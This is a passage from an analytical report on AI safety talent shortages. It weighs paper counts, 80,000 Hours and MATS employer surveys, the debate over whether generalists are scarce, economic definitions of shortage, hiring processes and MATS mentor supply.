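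The team acknowledged that the boundaries between these classes are fuzzy. A paper on why models invent facts could reasonably go into either of the first two. The team adjusted the instructions until the results seemed fair and published the model's reasoning for every paper so others can check it, but did not give an error rate against human judgement. The model labelled only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so it can't have wrongly included more than about one in 300 that year. Errors could be more common in recent years if authors now mention safety in abstracts where they would once have mentioned only robustness.

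The definition is also broad. Interpretability, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 53% of the safety papers. Many of these may have little bearing on catastrophic risk, but the team didn't score papers on this because it decided that language models were too poor at judging it. Much of the work that safety organisations consider central is also missing from the conferences. They published only nine papers in eight years on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. A large part of safety research appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts.

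Even so, McAleese's estimate of the technical headcount doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold. The existing researchers can't have become eight times as productive, so most of the extra papers must have come from people outside the organisations that field-builders usually count.

The team tested this by searching the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and having a language model check each match. It found such a connection for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and for 150 (16%) of the 954 from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve. Papers with a connection increased thirtyfold, but those without one went from 4 to 804. The team estimated that it had missed about 10% of the connections, which would change the 16% very little, though a longer list of organisations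 could change it more.

The ranking of organisations also depends on how the team assigned credit. MATS came first with 48 papers when each paper counted towards a single leading organisation. Under that rule, fellowships got credit even for papers that mentioned them only in the acknowledgements, while companies got credit only for papers their own staff led. Counting every affiliation instead puts Google DeepMind first with 107 papers, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

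The number of papers doesn't tell us the number of researchers, because a doctoral student may write one safety paper and move on, while a full-time researcher may write five or none. But the dataset is good evidence that a list of safety organisations now misses most of the people publishing on these topics. These people already have posts and, in many cases, supervisors. The team concluded that field-builders should put more effort into improving the quality and relevance of their work, as well as into adding researchers. That is plausible, especially if supervision is scarce, but the dataset doesn't measure quality, so it can't show how much there is to gain.

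### What a headcount reveals about a bottleneck

A total is most useful for judging scale. A field-builder who reviewed the published evidence in April 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships that year. McAleese had counted about 600 technical FTEs the previous autumn. Even if the true number of FTEs was twice that, and many fellows attended two programmes or already had jobs, the organisations on his list could have employed only a fraction of the fellows. Anyone proposing another fellowship for newcomers should therefore be able to say where its graduates will work.

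The comparison does not explain why there is so little room. Suppose that one in five of 600 technical staff can supervise and that each can take four juniors. The 120 seniors then have enough places for the other 480. If only one in ten can supervise, 60 seniors have 240 places for 540 juniors, and most of the juniors work without proper supervision. Both fields have 600 staff, but the second needs supervisors far more urgently. McAleese's tables don't separate juniors from seniors, and neither does the paper dataset.

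Small numbers in one area can also be misread. The technical table has only two organisations working mainly on AI control, with 11 FTEs between them. This could reflect a shortage of people, but it could equally mean that few donors want to pay for the work, that nobody is free to lead it, or that companies do it internally. To distinguish these explanations, a census would need to record each person's role and level of experience, how many people they supervise, and when they arrived and left, as well as how many funded posts employers had been unable to fill.

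## Asking employers which people they lack

Someone who runs a research team knows things that a headcount can't show, such as which posts have stayed empty, how many applicants came close to being hired, and whether a lack of money or of the team's own time has kept it from growing. Most published claims about which people AI safety lacks come from surveying or interviewing such employers.

### How to run the inquiry

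The analyst first lists employers by type and size, because a company with 100 safety staff and a group of five probably want different people. At each one, the analyst interviews whoever decides on hires and whoever would supervise the new person. The sample should also include funders, since they see proposals for organisations that don't exist yet. To measure change, the analyst has to interview the same employers again later.

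It helps to ask first about what has already happened, such as whom the team last hired, how long that took, which posts are still empty, and how many applicants met the requirements. The analyst can then ask whom the team would hire next if a salary became available tomorrow, and what would let it double in size. The answer to the last question may be office space or more of the director's time rather than a kind of person.

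Analysts should also ask employers separately how many people of each kind they want and how much they would gain from hiring one. A team may need one manager urgently and ten engineers less urgently. If the analyst asks only what such a team "needs most", some employers will name the manager and others the engineers.

Counting employers and counting posts can give different results. Suppose nine small groups each plan to hire one researcher and a large company plans to hire 12 software engineers. Nine of the ten employers want a researcher, but 12 of the 21 posts are for engineers. Someone deciding what a course should teach needs the number of posts, while the number of employers shows how widespread a shortage is. Analysts should also separate what people say about their own organisation from their opinions about the whole field, which they know less well.

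### 80,000 Hours' surveys

The early surveys covered effective altruism as a whole. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) collected answers from 38 people, mostly at a leaders' forum in Oakland. It tried to include every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who identified strongly with the movement, and only six of the people approached didn't answer. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) received answers from 37 people, while 18 didn't answer. Ten of the 37 worked on improving the long-term future and only six on poverty or animal welfare. The respondents included people from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as well as three from 80,000 Hours itself.

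In both years respondents said which skills their own organisation and the whole movement would need more of.

| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist research | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |

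80,000 Hours thought the results had changed little overall, but the number of people who said their own organisation needed operations staff doubled in a year. 80,000 Hours also recalled significant demand for web development in 2016, yet in 2017 nobody listed it as a need of the movement. Someone who spent a year retraining in response to the 2016 answers could have finished just as employers lost interest.

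The policy row shows why the two questions need to stay separate. Most organisations in the sample didn't do policy work, so few of them wanted policy experts, but many respondents thought the movement needed them. They may have been right, but it is easy to call for more of a skill when someone else will have to find and pay the person. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether respondents wanted these experts to join governments, work for existing policy organisations or found new ones.

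For the best-known question, employers in 2018 estimated how much money they would need to receive today to be indifferent to a typical recent recruit stopping work for three years. The median answer was $3 million for a senior recruit and $450,000 for a junior one, or $1 million and $150,000 a year. For senior recruits, the answers ranged from $380,000 at the tenth percentile to $20 million at the ninetieth. In 2017 the medians were $1 million for senior recruits and $250,000 for junior ones. That year, a single answer about senior staff raised the average from $3.6 million to $7.6 million, so the medians are a better guide than the averages.

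Readers found it hard to reconcile the figures with these organisations' hiring. Together, the organisations hired only about 30 to 50 people a year, and they sometimes rejected candidates who looked qualified. This was partly because the question was about someone the employer had already found, tested and trained. The next applicant might turn out to be unsuitable, and would need a manager's time in any case. An employer could therefore value its last recruit very highly and still have no use for most applicants.

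80,000 Hours also cautioned that respondents answered quickly, may have remembered the previous year's published figures, and were not asked to consider what else the donors' money or the employee's time could achieve. In May 2019 it added that the precise numbers were not a reliable guide to the decisions that job seekers, funders or employers face.

A question specific to AI had a similar weakness. Respondents said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to bring in one more person able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. But some respondents may have imagined the money coming out of that year's grants for similar work, and others out of global health spending decades later. Someone who imagined the second could give a much higher figure without thinking the researcher any more useful.

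Simpler questions gave more believable results. In 2018, respondents rated how much a lack of talent held their organisations back at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a lack of funding at 1.5. In 2017, the median respondent thought that doubling the pool of good applicants would let their organisation do 40% more good, compared with 28% for doubling its funding. Both results suggest that a lack of people held organisations back more than a lack of money, though only 18 people answered the 2017 question.

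Many organisations gave low scores to both money and talent, and 80,000 Hours suggested that they might lack management capacity. One respondent to its 2017 survey had already written that the bottleneck was "something like coming to trust and train people". AI safety employers told MATS something similar eight years later. The scales could not record such an answer, but an interviewer could have asked the respondent what they meant.

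80,000 Hours collected more data in 2019. It had considered replacing the questionnaire with longer conversations with fewer people, so that respondents could think through their answers until they were happy with them. MATS later used interviews and asked only about AI safety.

### What each kind of employer wanted in 2024

To compare the answers from MATS's 31 interviews in 2024, yams and colleagues sorted people into three types: Connectors, who originate research directions; Iterators, who run experiments quickly; and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. Few people belong wholly to one type, and the differences between types shrink as people gain experience.

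| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already has the ideas |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | The team has outgrown its founders' management |
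| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer established directions |

The companies wanted experienced Iterators who could also write very good software, because a weaker programmer would get lost in their enormous codebases. Groups with fewer than ten staff usually could not afford a manager and could do without one. The need for Amplifiers became strong at around 20 staff. Some growing organisations had hoped for a manager who also had original research ideas, but decided this wasn't essential after finding that people with strong ideas were often less willing to compromise.

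Independent researchers have no employer, so the row for them is based on what funders said instead. Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established directions, so yams and colleagues inferred that they would prefer Iterators. That seems reasonable, but it concerns what funders will pay for, and they could be wrong about which directions deserve the money.

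The table does not include university researchers. They also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than the other employers did, particularly people who could relate today's models to older ideas in AI.

Almost nobody else was looking for Connectors. One interviewee complained about the many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Plenty of would-be Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, so yams and colleagues suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones.

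Asking employers which people they lack is useful for forecasting who will get hired, but it is much weaker evidence of what the field needs. A group built around one founder's ideas has little use for a second founder, who might instead start another group and create five jobs. No existing employer would report those jobs as missing. The 2024 report mostly leaves out the need for founders, partly because it depends on what strategy the whole field should follow. Funders can judge that need better than employers can. An interviewer could ask them which organisations they would fund if the right founder appeared, and how many credible proposals they have received for each.

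#### A dispute about managers

An interpretability researcher at Anthropic objected to the ranking for large companies. The researcher's team considered managers its most important hires and had said in April 2024 that a lack of management capacity was likely to limit its growth. The role was hard to fill because it required research or engineering experience, people skills, and enthusiasm for the team's agenda. The researcher also thought the report undervalued research engineers, without whom one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible.

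The co-author replied that the two accounts were compatible. Because one manager lets a company take on several Iterators, the company can value a manager more than an Iterator and still need more Iterators than managers. Many organisations also promote managers from within, so they need fewer outside hires for those roles. The co-author regarded research engineers as mostly Iterators with different technical skills.

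The reply works if the table ranks the types by how many people employers want, which is what MATS needed to know to choose its fellows. But yams and colleagues said only that the symbol between types meant employers "prioritized" one over the other. A reader could easily conclude that a company safety team would rather hire another Iterator than the manager it had been seeking for months. Grouping research engineers and research scientists as one type also hides a difference that matters a lot to someone choosing what to study.

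### What had changed by late 2025

John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews for MATS's update, speaking to hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. Most concerned technical work. Having a single interviewer makes the conversations easier to compare, but one person's impressions then shape the whole result. Teichman described the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

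Employers in technical work now described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others, which had made them very selective. Even those with money to hire looked for people who could set their own direction and be useful immediately.

More supervisors would not help every employer, because some large organisations had enough capacity to supervise but couldn't hire due to internal limits on staff numbers. At the AI companies, safety research staff test new methods, while implementation staff build them into products without making the model worse at other things, such as coding or following instructions. The implementation jobs need senior software engineers, and the companies fill them mostly from their existing staff, so another outside fellowship would do little to relieve any shortage in these roles.

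Technical employers still wanted Iterators, but they also wanted people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size, and decide what to do next without constant advice. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine work of running experiments. MATS thought that producing people who set research agendas might already be worth more to the field than adding staff to existing agendas, even though employers were not yet asking for such people.

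This is a forecast, and such forecasts were unreliable in 2024. A co-author of that year's report warned a reader who was thinking about teenagers' careers that interviewees' predictions about future needs had not consistently pointed the same way. Interviewees agreed more in 2025, perhaps because the effects of AI tools had become easier to see, or because employers had been reading the same arguments. Employers know their own vacancies, but they aren't necessarily experts on how quickly AI will improve.

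A reader of the update asked how well the 2024 findings had held up. The author replied that MATS had not expressly assessed them. His impression was that the three types were still useful, but that the emphasis was moving from plain Iterators towards people who combined speed with research judgement. He also thought the earlier predictions were right in direction but could change, and suggested checking again in two years.

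Checking employers' predictions against later hires would be a good idea, but it would be difficult because the published MATS reports don't record what each employer said or how many agreed with each point. Even the change from 2024 to 2025 is hard to interpret. The 2024 report said little about supervision as a limit on hiring, though it did find demand for managers. Supervision may have become scarcer since then, or MATS may have spoken to different people or asked them about it more directly.

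MATS could test whether employers can predict their own hiring needs even one year ahead. It could privately record each employer's planned hires by role, then ask a year later which posts the employer had filled and which it had abandoned. Publishing only the totals would keep employers anonymous, at least if the sample were large enough.

Counts would also make the employers' advice easier to interpret. Some told MATS that a three-month fellowship project was too short to show whether someone could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could assess four or five times as many candidates. Both groups may be right for their own purposes, but a funder can't tell how many employers were in each.

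### Governance employers

The evidence is thinner for governance. In 2024, yams and colleagues had too little data from governance organisations to include them. Sam Clarke's 2023 inquiry into governance hiring relied on only a few conversations. The 2025 update covers policy work, but MATS warned that it had done fewer interviews on policy.

Those interviewees said candidates most often lacked a real understanding of policy combined with experience inside government. Many technically strong people didn't know which agencies existed, what powers regulators had, or how Congress's work differed from the executive branch's. Employers thought people learned much of this only by working in government or alongside someone who had. They also wanted people who could explain technical matters in a short memo, get on with opponents, and accept getting only part of what they asked for.

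The author added in a comment that these jobs fit the Amplifier type only loosely. Some employers wanted a person who could take a general idea and get a government to act on it, a much narrower profile than "someone good at communication" because it requires technical knowledge and judgement about institutions as well as clear writing.

This is a sensible description of policy work, but it does not measure how many such people are missing. It also leans towards the United States. A think tank in Brussels or a regulator in London may want different knowledge, and pay scales or security clearance can prevent a government from hiring a suitable person even when one is available. To establish what governance most lacks, an analyst would need separate samples of government offices, think tanks and company policy teams, preferably in more than one country.

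### Are generalists the larger gap?

Other field-builders think the scarcest people are generalists, hired to run programmes, operations or communications rather than to do research. This group has some overlap with MATS's Amplifiers, but many generalists have no technical background.

A writer made an early version of the argument in 2025, after finishing a pre-university fellowship and then spending six months applying to others without success. The writer counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers, and concluded that the pipeline was over-optimised for research. People who might be excellent at running an organisation had to compete as researchers first or go elsewhere.

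The post drew on about 30 hours of research, conversations with people in the field, and a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism. That survey appears to be the one Rethink Priorities ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum. A shorter version for other organisations got only seven replies. The writer reported that the seven most valued skills all involved management or communications. An experienced hiring manager disagreed, because two of the seven were strategic leadership and expertise in government, which are different from both management and communications.

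The same hiring manager also challenged the post's main example, which imagined two applicants for a senior management job. One was a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager, and the other was a technology manager with a business degree who had come to AI safety in mid-career. The writer thought employers gave the former fellow an unfair advantage. The hiring manager had successfully taught researchers to manage people but didn't know how to give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities, and so would have chosen the former fellow. The writer replied that this had changed their mind. The argument is strongest for managing technical research and matters much less for running a fellowship or an events team.

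In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates made the most confident case for generalists in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. They drew on two years of running talent programmes, their own hiring experience, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They counted roughly seven fellowships for people outside research, with about 300 fellows a year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 in research fellowships. They estimated that field-building organisations hired only five to ten generalists a year from the available programmes.

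Topaz and colleagues reported that organisations they knew often found dozens of qualified applicants for a research post. For other posts, the organisations might get hundreds of applications but find only zero to five people who met the basic requirements. Topaz and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and kept the organisations' identities vague. They argued that generalists were harder to find than researchers and that the shortage of generalists held the field back more, but they did not claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher.

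Overly strict requirements could be one reason there are so few qualified applicants. Topaz and colleagues agreed that an accountant or lawyer can do well without knowing about AI safety, but they thought programme managers needed a strong commitment to the mission and a good understanding of the field. A commenter who managed programmes at a think tank replied that a good manager could learn a new field in two or three weeks. One author answered that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers often take months to learn enough to make them well, and sometimes never do.

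In 2024, yams and colleagues at MATS had been more hopeful. They thought many people outside the field had Amplifiers' skills, and that organisations often hired them successfully even if these hires had little previous contact with AI safety. But they found that too few were entering the field to meet demand.

Two people trying to move into generalist work also studied which people employers lack. They approached about 20 organisations, most of which worked on field-building or governance. By the time they published, they had done seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written answer. Several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, and one described a recruit with no background in it who quickly became very valuable. Some insisted that research managers need research experience, but others disagreed.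 A reader doubted that anyone could learn the field so fast without a lot of individual help, and suspected that people who said so had low standards.

A programme organiser who replied to Topaz and colleagues had found it hard to hire from outside the field. The organiser solved this by running volunteer days and recruiting the people who got things done.

What a funder should do depends heavily on how quickly outsiders learn. If a capable manager from another charity can learn the job in three weeks, the cheapest remedy is to advertise more widely and drop the requirement for experience in AI safety. If it takes six months, a paid residency makes more sense. Employers could find out by hiring a few experienced outsiders alongside people from the field and having the same manager assess their decisions after three and six months. The sample would be small, but it would be better evidence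 than the anecdotes both sides rely on now.

The smaller interview study also found less agreement that there was a shortage. One leader of a small, established research organisation said hiring generalists was not among its main problems, since it had filled its last vacancy through a personal recommendation. A participant who matched candidates with employers said about half of the AI safety roles they handled in a year were close to operations. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation with good contacts can fill its posts even when others can't. The interviewers' possible explanations included a shortage across the whole field, a shortage limited to certain senior roles, and a temporary one that organisations notice whenever someone leaves.

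Much of the disagreement with MATS may come from who was asked. MATS's interviewees worked mainly in technical research, where a lead can easily list experiments for another Iterator to run. The people arguing for generalists run talent programmes and talk to others who do, and their own organisations mostly hire generalists. Each group could be describing its own hiring accurately and still be wrong about what the field as a whole needs.

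The people running the inquiries also stand to gain from the answers. Topaz and colleagues used the same post to diagnose the shortage and to announce a new three-month residency for generalists, run by Kairos and another organisation, Constellation. The two interviewers had first planned to create fellowships for people like themselves, though they disclosed this, listed the ways it might bias them, and asked for evidence against their view. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event page for people hoping to enter the field, stated that "two recent analyses converge" on the shortage. Two analyses provide less than twice the evidence of one if they draw on the same few employers, or if one has influenced the other.

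The diagnosis may still be right, since people who run programmes may well notice a shortage first. An interviewer with no programme to promote could check this by asking the same employers, as well as some who had filled their generalist posts easily, and publishing the questions and the number of employers who gave each answer.

A reader of the smaller study suggested looking at how much AI safety organisations spend on each kind of role. The interviewers thought this was worth exploring, though past spending might not reflect present needs. Researchers could at least use spending data to check what employers say against what they do. If an organisation calls operations its worst bottleneck but has never advertised an operations post, or offers half a researcher's salary for one, a training programme may not solve its problem.

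## Checking employers' answers against applications, vacancies and mentoring places

An employer that complains of a shortage may have a funded post it cannot fill, or it may want more staff than it can pay for or better applicants than it gets. Data on pay, vacancies and applications can help distinguish these situations, but only once it is clear what counts as a shortage.

### What economists mean by a shortage

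For much of the postwar period, American employers had trouble finding enough engineers and scientists. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked whether this was a shortage and in what sense one could exist. The economists Blank and Stigler looked at pay, reasoning that if scientists were scarce, their salaries should have risen relative to those in other occupations. According to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, a free-market account of the debate, scientists' relative salaries had not risen.

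*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) describes a shortage as firms wanting to hire more workers than they can find at the wage they currently pay. Normally the vacancies push wages up, which attracts workers and discourages some employers from hiring until the shortage disappears. But if demand keeps growing, wages may never rise enough to end the shortage.

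Suppose that at any given salary, employers want 100 more researchers each year than the year before. Every extra $1,000 of salary closes 10 vacancies. Employers react slowly, raising salaries by $100 a year for each vacancy they have. With 20 vacancies they raise salaries by $2,000 a year, which closes only 20 posts while growing demand opens 100. With 100 vacancies they raise salaries by $10,000 a year, which closes 100 posts, so the number of vacancies stops growing:

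lasting vacancies = yearly growth in demand ÷ (vacancies closed per dollar × yearly raise per vacancy)

The number of lasting vacancies is 100 ÷ (0.01 × 100) = 100. If employers reacted twice as fast, only 50 vacancies would last, but salaries would still rise by $10,000 a year because that increase is needed to offset the growth in demand. Arrow and Capron (1959) called this a dynamic shortage in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* and applied the idea to engineers and scientists.

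Pay alone is therefore an unreliable test of a shortage. Many AI safety organisations depend on grants and may be slow to raise salaries. If employers in the example never raised them, the number of vacancies would grow by 100 every year, but a funder who looked only at pay would see no shortage.

Arrow also considered linked markets, in which one type of worker can replace another. If theoretical mathematicians become expensive, employers can use more computing instead, which raises demand for electrical engineers. Pay can therefore rise even in a market where demand would not have grown on its own. Similarly, AI companies competing for machine-learning researchers could raise the pay a small safety group has to offer.

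This model doesn't fit supervisors and juniors, because they are not substitutes. A team that can't find a supervisor wants fewer juniors. Senior pay could therefore rise while hundreds of juniors look for work, and the field's average salary would not show either problem.

### Pay, vacancies and requirements in AI safety

The most useful pay figures would track the same role over several years and compare its pay with what the people in it could earn elsewhere. For example, they could compare a research engineer's salary at a safety non-profit with one at an ordinary software company. Trainees' stipends are a much weaker guide.

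In summer 2023, MATS fellows received $40 an hour. In a MATS survey, former fellows said they would have come for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. The respondents had all accepted the higher rate and knew how the programme had turned out, so few of them would have been deterred by low pay. MATS and its partner cut the rate to $30 for the following winter, which made room for about 18 more people. MATS heard of one person whom the lower rate had deterred.

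MATS is offering $19,200 for winter 2027. The programme runs from 19 January to 10 April, according to MATS's announcement, so the rate is back to about $40 an hour for a 40-hour week. MATS has far more applicants than places, so it can hardly have needed to raise the rate to fill the programme. It may be competing for the strongest applicants, or it may have more money.

Vacancy data are informative if they record how long a funded post stayed open and what happened to the applicants, including whether any declined an offer. A permanent advertisement that collects CVs in case someone exceptional applies is not a vacancy in Arrow's sense. If three people in a row turn down a job over salary, the employer has found qualified people but is paying too little.

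Employers facing a shortage might also lower their requirements, perhaps by accepting managers with no background in AI safety. The technical employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 had instead become very selective, which fits a shortage of supervisors better than a general shortage of people.

### 670 applications for one post

In 2026, the two aspiring generalists who had interviewed field-building and governance organisations did 25 more interviews. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, and the rest were with organisation leaders and recruiters. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, technology, government and healthcare. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs.

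One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, yet interviewees described other posts that stayed open for months. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders, and a work trial. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted earlier.

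These are individual cases, and the sample probably leans towards people with complaints, because most of the professionals came forward after reading the first article and someone who had found a job quickly would have had less reason to. The interviewers also did not separate those who had got in from those still trying. Even so, an employer with hundreds of applicants can fail to fill a post for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

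| Why the post stays empty | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Too few qualified people | An outside expert rereads the rejected applications and finds almost nobody who could do the job |
| Too little supervision | The team turns away people it considers good enough, then hires soon after gaining a manager |
| Poor screening | People rejected on their CVs do well when they take the work test anyway |
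| Caution about bad hires | Several finalists pass every test and the team appoints none of them |
| Unfamiliar credentials | Outsiders with the same test scores as insiders get fewer offers |
| Low pay | The chosen candidates decline |

A lack of qualified people can't be the whole explanation. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance. But some candidates who look qualified may not be. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A recruiter had met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience listed on their CVs, and several interviewees blamed AI tools for the large number of applications that matched the job description too neatly.

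When few applicants are suitable, even a fairly accurate first screen can produce a shortlist of mostly weak candidates. Suppose 20 of 670 applicants could do the job well, and a quick look at each CV passes 80% of those 20 and 10% of the rest. The shortlist would contain 16 strong candidates and 65 weak ones, or about four weak candidates for every strong one. The employer might reasonably conclude that the field had little talent, although 16 people on the list could do the job. Reading every application would take under six hours at 30 seconds each, the time one interviewee reported, or about 56 hours at five minutes each.

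The burden on applicants is larger. The interviewers calculated that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, they spend 2,000 hours in total. Even if AI wrote 90% of the applications with almost no effort from the applicants, the rest would take 200 hours. Seven of the professionals could no longer sustain their search. One employer's slow or unreliable hiring process can therefore drive people out of the pipeline who might have suited another employer.

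#### What caution costs

Seven of the professionals thought AI safety employers were too conservative in hiring, and some said employers explicitly preferred leaving a post empty to risking the wrong person. They contrasted this with the field's willingness to take risks when making grants. The preference has some justification, since a bad hire can do real damage in a team of six, but it is easy to overlook the harm from leaving a post empty.

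Suppose a good hire would be worth $20,000 a month to an organisation after salary, and that a three-month hiring process leads to a bad hire 20% of the time and an eight-month process 15% of the time. The extra five months cost $100,000 in lost work and reduce the risk of a bad hire by five percentage points, so the longer process pays off only if a bad hire costs more than $2 million. An employer's figures may differ, but anyone defending an eight-month process should be able to estimate them.

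A commenter who had worked in regulated finance said that employers there generally accepted bad hires as a normal part of business and saw unfilled posts as the bigger risk. They limited the harm from bad hires through consistent hiring and good supervision afterwards. Supervision is harder for an AI safety group whose managers have no time, so a group that is reluctant to hire because it lacks supervision can look excessively cautious.

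#### Unfamiliar credentials

Nine of the candidates didn't know which signs of ability employers were looking for, and three organisations admitted they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended or whether they used the right vocabulary. These questions may identify people who care about the mission, but they also favour people with time to attend events.

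A former public-health official commented that several people had told her that government employees were too rigid for AI safety. But governance employers had told MATS that too few candidates had worked inside government. Different employers hold these views, but a candidate who hears only the first may give up.

The interviewees' examples show that screening, caution and unfamiliar credentials can each keep a good candidate out, but not how often this happens. An employer could find out by removing applicants' names, employers and programmes from 50 old applications, including some from people it had interviewed, and asking two experienced reviewers to score them separately. If the reviewers disagree widely, the screen is unreliable. If they agree that almost nobody was suitable, the employer is right about the applicants.

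### Were there too few mentors?

MATS has published better figures on supervision than on jobs. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors, and together they expected to take 223 scholars (as MATS then called its fellows). MATS planned to admit only 80, so there were nearly three offers of supervision for every place. This appears at first to contradict the claim that supervisors are scarce.

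However, someone who gladly offers to mentor a MATS scholar may not have room for an employee, because mentoring demands much less. MATS pays the scholars, houses them and handles much of the administration, so a mentor gets research help in return for some of their time. In the winter 2023–24 programme, the median scholar reported that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or 20 hours over ten weeks. Supervising an employee at the same rate would take about 100 hours every year, and the employer would also have to find the salary.

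Even the 20 hours would displace other work. When MATS surveyed its mentors that winter, 95% said another scholar would take time from their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from their current scholars. If mentors' own research is more valuable than what their scholars go on to do, extra mentoring could set the field back.

#### Money, places or quality

In winter 2023–24, MATS did not have enough money to admit as many scholars as its chosen mentors wanted, and it described the marginal applicants it turned away as generally quite talented. Fifteen people joined an introductory training phase without a stipend because funds had run out. MATS also called mentor time the "limiting constraint" in the same report. The two claims are consistent if money limited the number of scholars that winter, while mentors' lack of time made it important to choose those scholars well.

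For the following winter's programme, MATS had 12 advisers rate mentor applicants out of 10. The median applicant had four reviews. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. It set these cut-offs partly to get good mentors and partly to have about 80 scholars. A rejected applicant might therefore have been acceptable in a larger programme.

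MATS's report does not give the number of scholars requested by mentors who were rated 7 or above. That number would settle whether a shortage of strong mentors limited the programme's size. If these mentors had asked for 150, MATS could have nearly doubled the programme without accepting weaker mentors, and money or places would have been the limit. If they had asked for 70, MATS could have grown only by relying on mentors the advisers had doubts about.

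Mentor quality may have mattered. In the summer 2024 programme, the median scholar shared a mentor with one other person, but in the winter it was two others. MATS could have spread 80 scholars across the 87 mentors who applied, but it gave larger groups to fewer mentors. It evidently thought that a third scholar with a highly rated mentor would gain more than a first scholar with a lower-rated one. MATS also considered topic, accepting relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied because it had decided after the previous winter that the subject was taking up too much of the programme.

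Outsiders can't easily check the advisers' judgement. One reader complained that the number of advisers who worked at AI companies or grantmakers revealed very little, and asked MATS to publish their names. MATS had said that it could not share details such as an adviser's opinion of a particular applicant. MATS could help by comparing advisers' ratings with what scholars later thought of their mentors, which it could do without identifying anyone.

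The supply of willing mentors has since grown. MATS's *Summer 2025* records that 115 people applied and 57 mentors took part with 98 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists plans for 100 mentors and 120 fellows, which would lower the number of fellows per mentor from 1.7 to 1.2. Some fellows have more than one mentor, so the ratio understates how many people each mentor helps. But a programme severely short of mentors would probably not plan for almost as many mentors as fellows.

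A lack of willing mentors therefore seems unlikely to have kept MATS from growing. Employers may still be short of people who can supervise permanent staff. A funder who wants to relieve that shortage should ask how many of MATS's mentors could take on an employee if someone else paid the salary.

People other than mentors can also do some of the supervision. In winter 2023–24, MATS gave most scholars a research manager who met them weekly, helped them plan and warned the mentor about problems. Mentors valued this help at a median of $3,000 and estimated that it gave them four more productive hours over the programme, too few to supervise another scholar. But 57% of mentors would probably not have given scholars this help themselves, so the managers mostly added supervision that would not otherwise have happened.

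### What scholars saw as their obstacles

MATS also asked the winter 2023–24 scholars, before and after the programme, about the obstacles to a successful career in AI safety research. The obstacles that shrank most were a lack of mentors, a lack of collaborators, inexperience with a particular research agenda, and difficulty writing grant proposals. At the start, 69% felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Funding became a more common obstacle. A thin publication record remained the most common, still named by over 60% at the end.

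This is roughly what one would expect if a programme supplied supervision but the next stage had too few funded places. MATS suggested that funding had grown as an obstacle because fewer mentors hired their scholars straight afterwards than in the previous programme. It also noted that scholars who have just received a stipend are less likely to think about money. The previous summer's scholars had shown the opposite pattern, with funding shrinking as an obstacle and publication record growing, so one round is not enough to establish a trend.

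Scholars' answers also reflect only their beliefs about what employers want. An employer might reject an applicant for poor judgement without saying so, and the applicant might blame a lack of papers. Still, the scholars were probably right that papers matter. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS's co-director, the host remarked that even admission to MATS required some tangible research output in practice. This is awkward for newcomers, since many apply to a fellowship to produce their first research.

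### Can selectors recognise the right people?

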